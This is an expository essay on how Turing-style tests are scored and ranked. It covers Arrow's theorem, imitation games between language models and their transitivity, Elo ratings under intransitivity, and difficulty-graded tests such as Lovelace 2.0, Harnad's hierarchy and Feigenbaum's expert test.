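Averages and medians both violate the third condition. A majority vote on each pair of programs satisfies it but may not produce an order, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

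Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so one way to avoid the problem is to collect more information than a ranking. If judges rate each program on a fixed scale without comparing it with the others, C's withdrawal does not change the ratings of A and B. But the tester then has to trust that different judges mean the same thing by a 4, and Epstein's committee chose ranking to avoid that difficulty.

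The theorem also proves only that every rule fails for some set of ballots, and the problem does not arise when the judges agree. In the 2014 contest, the four finalists had average ranks of 1, 2.25, 3.25 and 3.5. The winner, Rose, must have been first on all four ballots, so no other finalist's withdrawal could have cost it the prize. Third and fourth place were a quarter of a point apart, which is one place on one ballot. Mitsuku, which came last, had won in 2013 and won again in 2016.

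### Ranking imitations of one person

The Loebner judges compared programs with whichever people took part. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a ranking to test whether a program could pass for one particular person. A volunteer gave them about 72,000 private messages, spanning about ten years. From these they built five imitations on the same small language model. They fine-tuned one by training the model further on the messages. Two others looked up relevant old messages before replying, without further training. The last two did both.

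Judges saw a prompt, such as a question about what news the volunteer had seen recently, with the volunteer's real reply and the five imitations in shuffled order. They ranked all six by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Half of the 60 prompts were everyday chat and half were about personal opinions. Seven judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and another five were strangers who had read a short profile.

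The friends put the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers did not, and they ranked one imitation, which looked up old messages but had no fine-tuning, above the real reply significantly more often than below it. Yet that imitation and the other one without fine-tuning did worst with the friends. Guo and colleagues conclude that seeming human in general is not the same as seeming like a particular person. Fine-tuning mostly helped the imitations match the volunteer's style, while looking up messages helped them get the volunteer's opinions right.

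Their main measure, the share of rankings in which a reply comes first, depends on which other replies are included, as average ranks do. Suppose the real reply comes first in 40 of 100 rankings, and two nearly identical imitations come first in 30 each. The real reply seems to win, but if every judge who put one imitation first also preferred the other to the real reply, removing either imitation would leave the other ahead by 60 to 40. With five imitations built on one model, some vote splitting is likely.

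Guo and colleagues address this problem by using the full rankings to compare the real reply directly with the best imitation. Among the friends, the real reply still came out ahead, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. However, that calculation treats the rankings as independent, although the same seven people produced all of them and they all concerned one volunteer. Someone whose messages are less distinctive might be easier to imitate convincingly, even to friends.

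## Pairwise tests in which machines imitate and judge one another

Most of the judges so far have been people comparing machines with people. In a Turing-style test, a machine can also be the judge, and it can try to recognise another machine instead of a person.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017), in *The Meta-Turing Test*, proposed a contest in which every human and machine talks to every other participant and judges whether it is human or machine. A machine passes if people consistently take it for a human and it reliably identifies the machines that people recognise as machines. Walsh included the judging task to make the test harder for programs like Eugene Goostman, which change the subject when a question gets difficult, since dodging questions doesn't help a program find out who it is talking to.

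A test of judging alone would be easy to cheat. Watt's 1996 inverted Turing test measures only whether a machine can tell humans from machines as well as people can. A program could pass by giving everyone the same common-sense puzzles. In Walsh's contest, people would notice a participant that did nothing else and would call it a machine.

Walsh doesn't require a machine to catch other machines that people also take for human. Without this exception, one program's progress could make another fail. If program P passes partly because it catches program Q, and Q's developer then replaces Q with a version that fools everybody, P would no longer pass, even though it hasn't changed. The result still depends on which programs enter, because weak ones are easy to catch, so Walsh suggests admitting only the best programs available.

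### A judge that looks for itself

The Generalized Turing Test of Mitropolsky and colleagues has no human participants. To compare a system A with a system B, the tester does the following:

1. Start a copy of B and make it the judge.
2. Toss a coin to choose the hidden party, which is either another copy of B or a copy of A with instructions to imitate B.
3. Let the judge question the hidden party for as long as it likes.
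4. Record whether the judge answers "same as me" or "different".

A ranks at least as high as B, written $A \geq_\epsilon B$, if the judge is right with probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin.

Suppose the margin is 0.05. B recognises its own copies in 90 games out of 100 and catches A in 18 out of 100, so it is right 54 per cent of the time and A passes. When they swap roles, A recognises its own copies in 90 games out of 100 and catches B in 60 out of 100, so it is right 75 per cent of the time and B fails. A therefore ranks strictly above B.

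In *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests* (2012), Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues described imitation games between arbitrary programs and suggested rating the players as chess players are rated. They warned that the relations might not be transitive, meaning that A could rank at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, without A ranking at least as high as C. A low-ranked program, they wrote, might imitate a high-ranked one better than the other way round. Mitropolsky and colleagues say that nobody had asked whether such a relation is transitive, but the 2012 paper had already raised the question. A proof that the relation is transitive under certain conditions came only in 2026.

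### Why imitation may not carry over

The relation can seem to be always transitive. The argument is that if A can imitate everything B does, including its imitation of C, then A can imitate C.

Transitivity fails because B, as judge, tests only what it asks about. Suppose C has a password and asks for it whenever it judges. B knows the password and can imitate C perfectly, but when B is the judge, it chats about the weather. A is as good as B at chatting about the weather but doesn't know the password. B can't tell A from itself and C can't tell B from itself, so A ≥ B and B ≥ C, both with a margin of zero. But A ≥ C is false, because C asks for the password and catches A every time.

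Mitropolsky and colleagues' theorem closes this gap by assuming that B sometimes puts A through C's test. The theorem involves five quantities, and the example values are invented.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | The most advantage B has, as judge, over A imitating B | 0.01 |
| β | The most advantage C has, as judge, over B imitating C | 0.05 |
| ζ | The smallest share of its games as judge in which B asks the hidden party to imitate C and then questions it as C would | 0.5 |
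| γ | The most that B's questioning in C's manner can differ from C's own | 0.02 |
| δ | The chance that A does worse when it imitates C directly than when it imitates B imitating C | 0.02 |

If B also does at least as well as guessing in the rest of its games, then A ranks at least as high as C with the margin

$$\epsilon = \frac{\alpha}{\zeta} + \beta + \gamma + \delta$$

With the example values, this is 0.01/0.5 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.11, so C is right about A at most 61 per cent of the time.

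Dividing α by ζ accounts for the games in which B asks about something else. B is right in at most 51 per cent of its games overall, and in at least 50 per cent of the half that have nothing to do with C. It can therefore be right in at most 52 per cent of the other half, an advantage of 0.02. If B tried C's test in only one game in fifty, the first term would be 0.5. No judge can have a bigger advantage than that, so the theorem would rule nothing out.

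The published definition behind γ compares the next message B would send with the one C would send. Small differences could add up over a long conversation, so it is safer to read γ as covering the whole conversation.

Even when the conditions hold, the margin grows with each step. Values of 0.0025 for α, 0.1 for ζ, and 0.025 each for β, γ and δ are enough to get from A to C with a margin of 0.1. But measuring an advantage to within 0.0025 would take about 150,000 games. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that current language models meet the conditions, since nobody designed them to start their own imitation games while judging. The theorem shows how the relation could be transitive, but whether it is transitive for real models has to be measured.

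A much stricter kind of imitation is transitive without these assumptions. If A's replies have nearly the same probabilities as B's in every possible context, and B's as C's, then A's are close to C's, with a gap no larger than the sum of the other two. Testing cannot fully verify this kind of imitation, because nobody can try every possible context.

### Studying the target, and bringing in another judge

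Mitropolsky and colleagues address the password problem by letting A question a copy of B before the game starts, so A can ask it for the password.

The questioning has to stop before the game begins, or A could forward the judge's questions to a real B and send back the answers. Shieber describes the same trick in the ordinary Turing test, where a six-line program takes two tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. Both judges have a human conversation, although the program understands nothing.

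In the experiments, studying the target sometimes made A's imitation worse, even though A could have ignored what it learned. Preparation made the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation of Claude Opus 4.6 almost undetectable, but made its imitation of Mistral Large worse. Mitropolsky and colleagues read ten transcripts from cases where preparation hurt and found that the imitator sometimes reduced its target to a checklist or a caricature.

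The judge can also be a third system, D. Transitivity is then easier to get, because the same judge makes every comparison. If D uses the same questions for both targets in a share ζ of its games, the margin from A to C is

$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\zeta} - 1\right) + \frac{\alpha}{\zeta} + \beta$$

With ζ at 0.99, α at 0.01 and β at 0.05, the bound is about 0.065. With ζ at 0.5, the first term alone is 0.5 and the bound is useless, because this theorem doesn't assume that D does at least as well as guessing in its other games.

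The resulting order depends on the judge, D. In a small trial, DeepSeek V3.2 as judge ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, Gemini second and GPT-5.4 third, while Qwen3 32B ranked them in the opposite order. With only ten games for each combination, some of this difference is probably chance.

### Nine models and 2,160 games

The main experiment by Mitropolsky and colleagues used nine language models available in April 2026. Each model judged imitations by the other eight and by copies of itself. Each pairing of judge and imitator among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 played 40 games, and every other pairing played 25, for a total of 2,160. The table shows how often the judge was right in the games among those three models, excluding a few that couldn't be scored.

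| Judge | GPT-5.4 is the hidden party | Gemini is the hidden party | Opus is the hidden party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 (itself) | 36 of 38 | 39 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 40 | 38 of 40 (itself) | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 39 of 40 (itself) |

GPT-5.4 answered "different" almost every time, including for 32 of 39 copies of itself. Because it misjudged so many copies, it would be right only 59 per cent of the time even against an imitator it always caught, an advantage of 0.09 over chance. With a margin of 0.1, any system therefore ranks at least as high as GPT-5.4, including one that types at random.

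The ranking also isn't transitive, because one judge can't recognise itself. With a margin of 0.1, Gemini ranks at least as high as GPT-5.4 (the judge's advantage is 0.06), and GPT-5.4 ranks at least as high as Opus (−0.01). But Gemini doesn't rank at least as high as Opus, whose advantage as judge is 0.26.

Across all nine models, the relation was just under 60 per cent transitive at the strictest margin, zero, meaning that A ranked at least as high as C in that share of the cases where A ranked at least as high as B and B at least as high as C.

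This figure is hard to interpret because, with a margin of zero, small chance differences count as failures. If the nine models were identical, the relation would hold between every pair, but about half of the measured advantages would still be above zero by chance. About two thirds of the chains would close, rather than half, because A's and B's results against C both use the same estimate of how often C recognises itself. The comparison is rough, since the real models weren't identical and some of the measured differences are large, but a figure near 60 per cent could come mostly from small samples.

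The figure necessarily rises towards 100 per cent as the margin grows, because at a margin of 0.5 every model passes against every other and every chain closes.

When Mitropolsky and colleagues fixed the number of turns, Opus spotted Gemini's imitation of it 40 per cent of the time with one turn and 90 per cent with three or more. In the main experiment, where Opus decided when to stop, it caught Gemini only 55 per cent of the time, so it may have been stopping too soon. Gemini fooled a weaker judge, the small model Ministral 8B, nearly every time, however long the game.

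### Fooling and catching

Since the relation isn't reliably transitive, Mitropolsky and colleagues also give each model three scores. The fooling score is a model's average success at passing for the other eight. The distinguishing score is how often it judges correctly when half of the games involve copies of itself. The combined score is the average of the two. The last column gives each model's rank among the nine on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from standard benchmarks.

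| Model | Fooling | Distinguishing | Combined | Place on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 7 |
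| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 9 |

GPT-5.4 ranks first at fooling and sixth at distinguishing, which puts it third when the two are weighted equally. It would come first if fooling counted for 60 per cent or more. The definition of the test doesn't favour equal weights, so the order at the top depends partly on a choice about which ability matters more.

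A distinguishing score of 0.550 is barely better than the 0.5 a judge would get by saying "different" every time. GPT-5.4 caught about 92 per cent of imitators, but only by rejecting nearly everybody. Walsh considered preventing this with a rule that a machine shouldn't call any human a machine.

GPT-5.4's lead in fooling judges is partly an effect of the panel, because these scores, like average ranks, depend on which other models take part. GPT-5.4 is the strictest judge of the three leading models, and it judged Gemini and Opus but not itself. On the six other judges, which all three models faced, GPT-5.4 scores about 0.93 and Gemini and Opus about 0.89 each, so its lead falls from 0.18 to 0.04.

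### What repeated games can prove

More games would narrow the uncertainty in all of these numbers. Shieber's account of the Turing test as an interactive proof addresses how much the games can prove about a capacity. In an interactive proof, a method from computer science, a verifier questions a prover until luck is no longer a believable explanation for the prover's success.

Suppose a woman says she can tell two brands of tea apart. You toss a coin to decide which to pour and ask her which it is. If she can't tell, she has a one in two chance of being right once, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Repeating the test never gives you a proof in the usual sense, but it can make the chance of error as small as you like.

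Shieber applies this to conversation. Say that a system has the general capacity to converse if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. The tester picks $k$ conversations at random and passes the system if it manages three quarters of them. The chance that a system without the capacity passes is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations. This is a stronger conclusion than that the system did well in those 100, because it covers conversations that nobody had.

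The same reasoning counts against Block's lookup program. Shieber generously assumes that the universe could store 10<sup>200</sup> bits. A table of replies that size could cover a conversation of only about 670 characters of English, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

The weak point of Shieber's bound is its assumption that conversations are chosen at random, when judges actually ask what occurs to them. The bound covers bad luck in the choice of questions but not a habit of asking the wrong ones. Opus mistook GPT-5.4 for itself in all 40 games, and 400 more games would make that rate more precise but wouldn't reveal a difference that Opus never asks about.

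### Does agreement with the benchmarks show capability?

Mitropolsky and colleagues call the agreement with the benchmarks their most surprising result. The test has no set questions, yet the combined scores put the models in nearly the same order as the index, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). The researchers take this as new evidence in the old debate about whether success in a Turing test reflects real ability.

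Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest models, which are last on both lists. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.89 with the index and 0.6 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers. Random orders of six models would reach a correlation of at least 0.6 about one time in eight. GPT-5.4 also fits the index partly because its two extreme places, first and sixth, average out.

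Even perfect agreement wouldn't show what the test measures. A bigger, more expensive model is usually better at mathematics, and it has probably also been trained on more text by and about other chatbots, so it may have learned more about how they talk. Either advantage could produce this order.

The transcripts contain some evidence for both. Among games where a simple classifier could label at least one of the judge's questions, 63 per cent included a question on a subject such as mathematics, science or coding. But 89 per cent included one about the other party's identity, style or behaviour, and only 7 per cent had subject questions alone.

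Mitropolsky and colleagues then told the judges to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one substantive question. Most results barely changed, but some of Opus's fell sharply. It had caught Gemini in 22 of 40 games and now caught it in 1 of 25. Its catches of Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, fell from 24 of 25 games to 7. It still caught Ministral 8B in 24 of 25.

The Gemini result arguably supports the capability reading, since two models of similar ability should be hard to tell apart once style doesn't count. The Qwen result is much harder to explain that way, because Opus mostly missed a large gap in ability. When the judges were told to ask the hardest questions they could verify, Opus got back up to 15 of 25 against Qwen. So ability can show in these games if the judge looks for it, but by default Opus was mostly looking at something else.

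One could test directly whether the game mostly measures manner by training a weak model on transcripts of the others, so that it learns their manner and little else. If its fooling score rose and its benchmark scores didn't, the game would mostly be measuring manner. Mitropolsky and colleagues concede in their appendix that the agreement doesn't show that the test measures a single quantity such as general intelligence. They do show that imitation games can sort nine models of one generation roughly into strong and weak.

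### One number per player

They compare their scores to Elo ratings, which chess players have used since the 1960s. Elo's system gives each player a number $R$ and predicts that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent. The older Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve in different units. Testers usually fit it to all the results at once, whereas Elo ratings change after every game.

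In both systems, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, then A must beat C six times for every loss, even if A and C have never played each other.

This is why such ratings can't represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75 per cent of the time. If all three pairs play equally often, they all get the same rating, and the model predicts 50 per cent for every game. If A and C never meet, the model predicts that A would beat C 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 25 per cent. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove more generally that when "more likely to win against" isn't transitive, the ratings depend on who plays whom.

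This seems to matter little for language models on Chatbot Arena. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that Bradley–Terry scores understate people's preferences between closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. But statistical models that allow for cycles predicted new votes almost no better, and correcting for the family effect hardly changed the ranking. Similarly, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in an Arena data set, even though the data violate stronger forms of transitivity.

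Games between models show more upsets. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading language models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and eighth of ten at poker, while GPT-5.2 came first at poker and fourth at chess, so each game needs its own ranking. Even a single rating for poker would miss some results, because it has to predict that the worse player loses more often than it wins. GPT-5 mini lost far more at poker than any other model but won 65 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

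Some apparent cycles are only noise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found about two cycles in a typical sample of 1,000 Werewolf games, and none when they counted all 31,472. The Generalized Turing Test had 25 to 40 games for each combination, so any cycles in its results could also be noise. Cycles can also come from the judges. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that language models' pairwise preferences are often intransitive, and more so for weaker judges.

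Where cycles are real, a tester can give each player more than one number. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most real games as a mixture of transitive and cyclic parts, and several extensions of Elo can express both. In the simplest kind, which *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) analyses, each player has two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the chance that A beats B depends on

$$u_A v_B - u_B v_A$$

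If every $v$ is 1, this is the difference between two ratings, as in Elo. If three players sit at equal distances around a circle, with $u$ and $v$ as their coordinates, each beats the next and the last beats the first. Because such a cycle has no best or worst player, the numbers may no longer give a ranking.

An imitation game needs two ratings for each player because each one both imitates and judges. A tester could fit both ratings and let the odds that A fools B depend on A's rating for imitating and B's rating for judging. GPT-5.4 would then have a high rating for imitating and a separate one for how readily it answers "different". Two ratings still wouldn't capture the effect of a password, which gets an imitator past one particular judge but doesn't help against the others.

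## Tests graded by difficulty

All of these ratings depend on who else is playing. Some Turing-style tests instead give candidates harder and harder tasks, and a candidate's grade is the hardest level it reaches. That grade doesn't depend on the other candidates, just as the height a high jumper clears means the same whoever else competes.

### Adding constraints until the agent fails

*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), by the computer scientist Mark Riedl, replaces conversation with creative work. The test is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything. Under an earlier Lovelace Test, from 2001, a machine passed only if its designer couldn't explain how it had produced its output. Riedl thinks no machine can pass that test, because anyone able to build the machine could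 eventually explain its output.

The new test has four steps:

1. A human evaluator names a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints, which can be anything that ordinary language can express.
2. A referee who knows that type of artefact vetoes the demand if it would be unrealistic for an average person.
3. The agent makes the artefact.
4. The evaluator decides whether it is a valid example of its type and meets every constraint.

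Riedl's example is a love story with an alien abduction, in which the girl has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. The combination is unusual enough that the agent can't just find an existing story. The story doesn't have to be good, or better than an unskilled person could write.

The reference is an average person, whose abilities the referee has to estimate. No human competes against the agent, and the agent doesn't have to pass as human. Evaluators can be as hostile as they like, and Riedl wants them to choose constraints they expect the agent to fail.

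To get a grade, each evaluator sets a series of tests. The first has one constraint, the second has two, and so on until the agent fails. If $n_i$ is the first test that the agent fails with evaluator $i$, and $|H|$ is the number of evaluators, the agent's creativity is

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i}{|H|}$$

Suppose an agent fails Anna's fourth test, Ben's seventh and Carla's third. Its score is (4 + 7 + 3) / 3, or about 4.7. Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but the agent passed only 3, 6 and 2, which average about 3.7. The error doesn't affect comparisons, because it adds one to every agent's score.

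A bigger problem is that the number of constraints is a poor measure of difficulty. A story with a cat, a dog and a horse in it meets three constraints but is easier to write than a story without the letter "e", which meets only one. Ben may have set easier constraints than Carla. Riedl accepts that measuring the difficulty of a set of constraints may need further work, and hopes that using many evaluators will even out these differences.

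The number of evaluators would have to be large, because each one stops at the first failure and a single slip can end the run early. An agent that passes 90 per cent of its tests, however many constraints they have, will first fail at the tenth test on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Three evaluators could easily give it an average of 5 or 15. An agent that passes 95 per cent of its tests would average 20, so the score measures reliability as well as the difficulty an agent can handle.

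The referee's veto also puts a ceiling on the test. If an agent can do everything an average person can, the evaluators run out of permitted demands before it fails, and $n_i$ is undefined. This has become a practical concern since 2014, when most story generators needed a description of the story's world in advance, because a language model will now write the talking-cat story on request.

### From pen pal to physical copy

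In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad describes levels of testing that get harder as the candidate has to match more.

| Level | What has to be indistinguishable from a human |
|---|---|
| t1 (the "t" is for "toy") | Some fragment of human ability, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in words, as a pen pal |
| T3 | Everything in T2, and everything a person can do with a body in the world |
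| T4 | Everything in T3, and the internal workings, such as the activity of the nerves |
| T5 | Every physical respect, down to the molecules |

T2 is the usual Turing test, but Harnad makes it much harder by requiring the candidate to keep up the correspondence for a lifetime, and with many people. In his view, fooling 70 per cent of people once has no scientific meaning.

He thinks even this is too weak, because of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined carrying out by hand a program that writes perfect letters in Chinese. He would do everything the program does without understanding a word, so passing T2 by computation alone doesn't guarantee understanding. The argument doesn't work against T3, because a robot's seeing and moving are not just computation, and Searle couldn't take them over by following instructions.

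To show that nothing above T3 is needed, Harnad asks the reader to imagine that nine close friends of forty years all turn out to be man-made. Three match humans only in behaviour and do not bleed. Three have the right internal workings but are made of synthetic materials, and three are made of real biological molecules. Harnad asks which of them could safely lose their civil rights, and expects everyone to answer "none".

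Fewer mechanisms could produce a pass at each higher level of Harnad's hierarchy. There are many ways to build a machine that plays chess, for example, and far fewer ways to build one that does everything a person does. A pass at a higher level therefore rules out more explanations, which makes the hierarchy closer to a scale of evidence than to a scale of ability. The levels don't measure how much of a mind a candidate has, since Harnad gives all nine friends the same standing.

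The hierarchy is also a coarse scale for existing machines. In 2001, Harnad put every model of the mind so far at t1. A draughts program and a program that can chat for an hour would share that level, with no way to rank one above the other. Language models have made the boundary between t1 and T2 more interesting. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), written as a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls the model's verbal abilities astounding but denies that it understands, because it has never connected its words with things by seeing or handling them.

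### Judges from the National Academies

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a test of depth. He had developed expert systems, programs that apply a large stock of specialist knowledge to one narrow field. Feigenbaum (2003) writes in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* that some of these were world-class at their tasks, and that one was in use at NATO's air operations centre during the Bosnian campaign. None of these programs would have passed Turing's test, and neither would a machine that matched Einstein at devising physical theories but couldn't handle ordinary language.

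His alternative uses three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the computer competes with a member of the US National Academies. Another member from the same field judges, without knowing which is which. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations, as one might with a colleague. The organisers can restrict everyone to the jargon of the field, so that a weak grasp of everyday English doesn't matter. The computer succeeds if the judge can't reliably pick out the human in one of the three fields.

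This rule is lenient unless the judges play many rounds. Suppose each judge plays five rounds and must get all five right to count as reliable, since someone guessing would get at least four right about 19 per cent of the time. A judge who spots the computer in 80 per cent of rounds will get all five right only about a third of the time. The computer will then succeed in at least one of the three fields about 96 per cent of the time, even though experts usually recognise it.

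Feigenbaum also suggests intermediate levels for the test, which require human-level performance at the end of a college major, then a master's degree, then a PhD.

At the top of the ladder, as in the imitation game, a machine can fail by being too good. Feigenbaum points out that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to tell from the Academy member because it would offer good theories that no human had reached. A tester could distinguish this from ordinary failure by also asking the judge whose answers were better.

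### Two hours instead of five minutes

Testers can also keep the conversational format and make the questioning harder. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In a friendly conversation, an ordinary person chats with the candidate and implicitly compares it with other ordinary people. In aggressive probing, an AI expert looks for weaknesses and compares the candidate with an ideally intelligent human. Presumably many real people would fail the harder test.

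Longer tests ought to be harder to pass too, but the evidence is weak. Jones and Bergen's judges may have done slightly better in fifteen-minute games than in five-minute ones, and extra turns helped one language model recognise another's imitation of it. In the speech test, Li and colleagues found no significant trend in judges' accuracy as the recordings got longer, but those recordings lasted a minute at most and the judges couldn't ask questions.

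A much longer test is supposed to settle a bet from 2002. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that none would. The rules are in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, one computer and three humans. That makes 24 hours of interviews. Each judge then says whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must

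- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and
- get a median rank at least as high as those of two of the three humans.

This rule is stricter than the Loebner Prize committee's, which had asked a program to match only one human. Even a perfect imitation could fail, because a computer exactly as convincing as the three humans would finish in the top two of four about half the time, or a little more since ties count in its favour. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but include no method for combining them. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, has to work out the details.

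Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the 20,000-dollar stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kurzweil could have claimed victory when Eugene Goostman made the news. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that he instead found the program lacking, published a transcript of it and predicted a long period of dubious claims. The bet still appears to be open, and five-minute results like GPT-4.5's don't count towards it. If no computer passes earlier, there will be a final session in 2029. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Matthew_Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether a computer will pass under the bet's rules. The site's forecasters have put the chance at 85 per cent.

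### A grade from yes-or-no answers

Chris McKinstry proposed the minimum intelligent signal test, which replaces conversation with yes-or-no questions, such as whether Earth is a planet or whether people sometimes lie. He collected about 80,000 of these questions and called them Mindpixels. No one has to judge the answers, and the answer key provides the only comparison with humans.

Each answer is right or wrong, but the share of right answers is a graded score. A program that guesses has a 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> (1 in 1,048,576) chance of getting 20 out of 20 questions right. McKinstry argued that a program that kept scoring 20 out of 20 on new questions should count as intelligent. He wanted to find out whether a program was intelligent at all, not to measure degrees of intelligence.

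Anyone who does want to use the score as a measure has to allow for guessing. If a program knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

A program that gets 15 out of 20 yes/no questions right probably knows only about half of the answers, assuming it guesses evenly on the rest. A program that always says "yes" gets whatever share of the questions have "yes" as the answer.

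Critics of the test objected that nobody can store an answer to every question. A program may have learned that the sun is bigger than a foot but be unable to say whether it is bigger than an egg yolk. This seems more like a reason to write new questions than to drop the test, since the egg yolk question separates a program that understands sizes from one with a stored list.

The total also doesn't show which questions the candidate got wrong. Two programs can score 15 even if one missed five obscure facts and the other answered as if people never lie.

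### When a ladder is a scale

In the 1940s the social scientist Louis Guttman worked out when a total score reveals the individual answers. The items must be ordered so that anyone who passes one level also passes every level below it, just as someone who can jump two metres can jump one. Two candidates who both score 3 on such a test passed the same three levels, and a candidate with a higher score can do everything that a lower-scoring candidate can. The scores then form an ordinal scale, even if some levels are much further apart than others.

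Here are three invented candidates, one of which breaks the condition.

| Candidate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Levels passed | Hardest level passed | Levels passed before first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The counting method makes no difference for A and B. C ties with A if the tester adds up the passes, comes first if the tester goes by the hardest level passed, and comes last if the tester stops at the first failure, as Riedl's evaluators do.

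If a candidate fails one level and passes a harder one, that single result doesn't show that the levels are in the wrong order, because candidates make occasional mistakes. A candidate that passes level 3 in 90 per cent of attempts and level 4 in 60 per cent will fail level 3 and then pass level 4 about 6 times in 100, if the results are independent. Testers can repeat each level and compare the success rates.

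Harnad's levels from T2 upwards meet Guttman's condition by definition, since each includes the one below. Riedl's tests meet it if the evaluator keeps the old constraints and adds a new one each time, because a story that satisfies five constraints also satisfies the first four. But Riedl fixes only the number of constraints, so if the evaluator writes a new set each time, the fifth test can be easier than the fourth.

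Most ladders have no such guarantee, and machines often pass a hard level but fail an easier one. Feigenbaum's expert systems solved problems that were impossible for most people but couldn't hold an ordinary conversation. Current language models have far broader abilities, but they do this too. In the 2026 Game Arena contests, Gemini 3 Pro won at chess and finished outside the top three at poker, while GPT-5.2 won at poker and finished outside the top three at chess. If a top-three finish counts as a pass, then whichever game is ranked harder, one of the two models passed the harder level and failed the easier one.

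Conversation length can also fail as a measure of difficulty. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real group discussions from ones generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. They identified the human discussion 61 per cent of the time. Their success rose with the length of the discussion up to eight posts and then fell, until at sixteen posts they were close to guessing. A tester who graded difficulty by length would therefore find that the models did badly at eight posts and well at sixteen. Only the result at eight posts was statistically significant, so the later fall may be chance. If it is real, the models probably did better at sixteen posts because, as the paper suggests, readers lose focus in long threads.

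### Difficulty without human norms

Exam boards usually rank questions by how many people get them wrong. That ranking reflects difficulty for people and can easily be in the wrong order for a machine. For example, multiplying two nine-digit numbers is hard for us but trivial for a pocket calculator.

Hernández-Orallo, as part of a programme he calls universal psychometrics, discusses deriving difficulty from computation instead. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A tester could show the start of a letter series, ask for the next letter, and use the complexity of the pattern as the difficulty of the question. Hernández-Orallo thinks this lets the tester know what the question measures and generate new questions from first principles.

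One measure of this kind, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, also takes running time into account:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) \,\}$$

Here $p$ is any program that produces $x$, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. Suppose one program for a series is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, for a total of $20 + \log_2 1024 = 30$. Another is 26 bits long but takes 4 steps, for a total of $26 + \log_2 4 = 28$. If no other program has a lower total, the difficulty of the series is 28 for every test taker.

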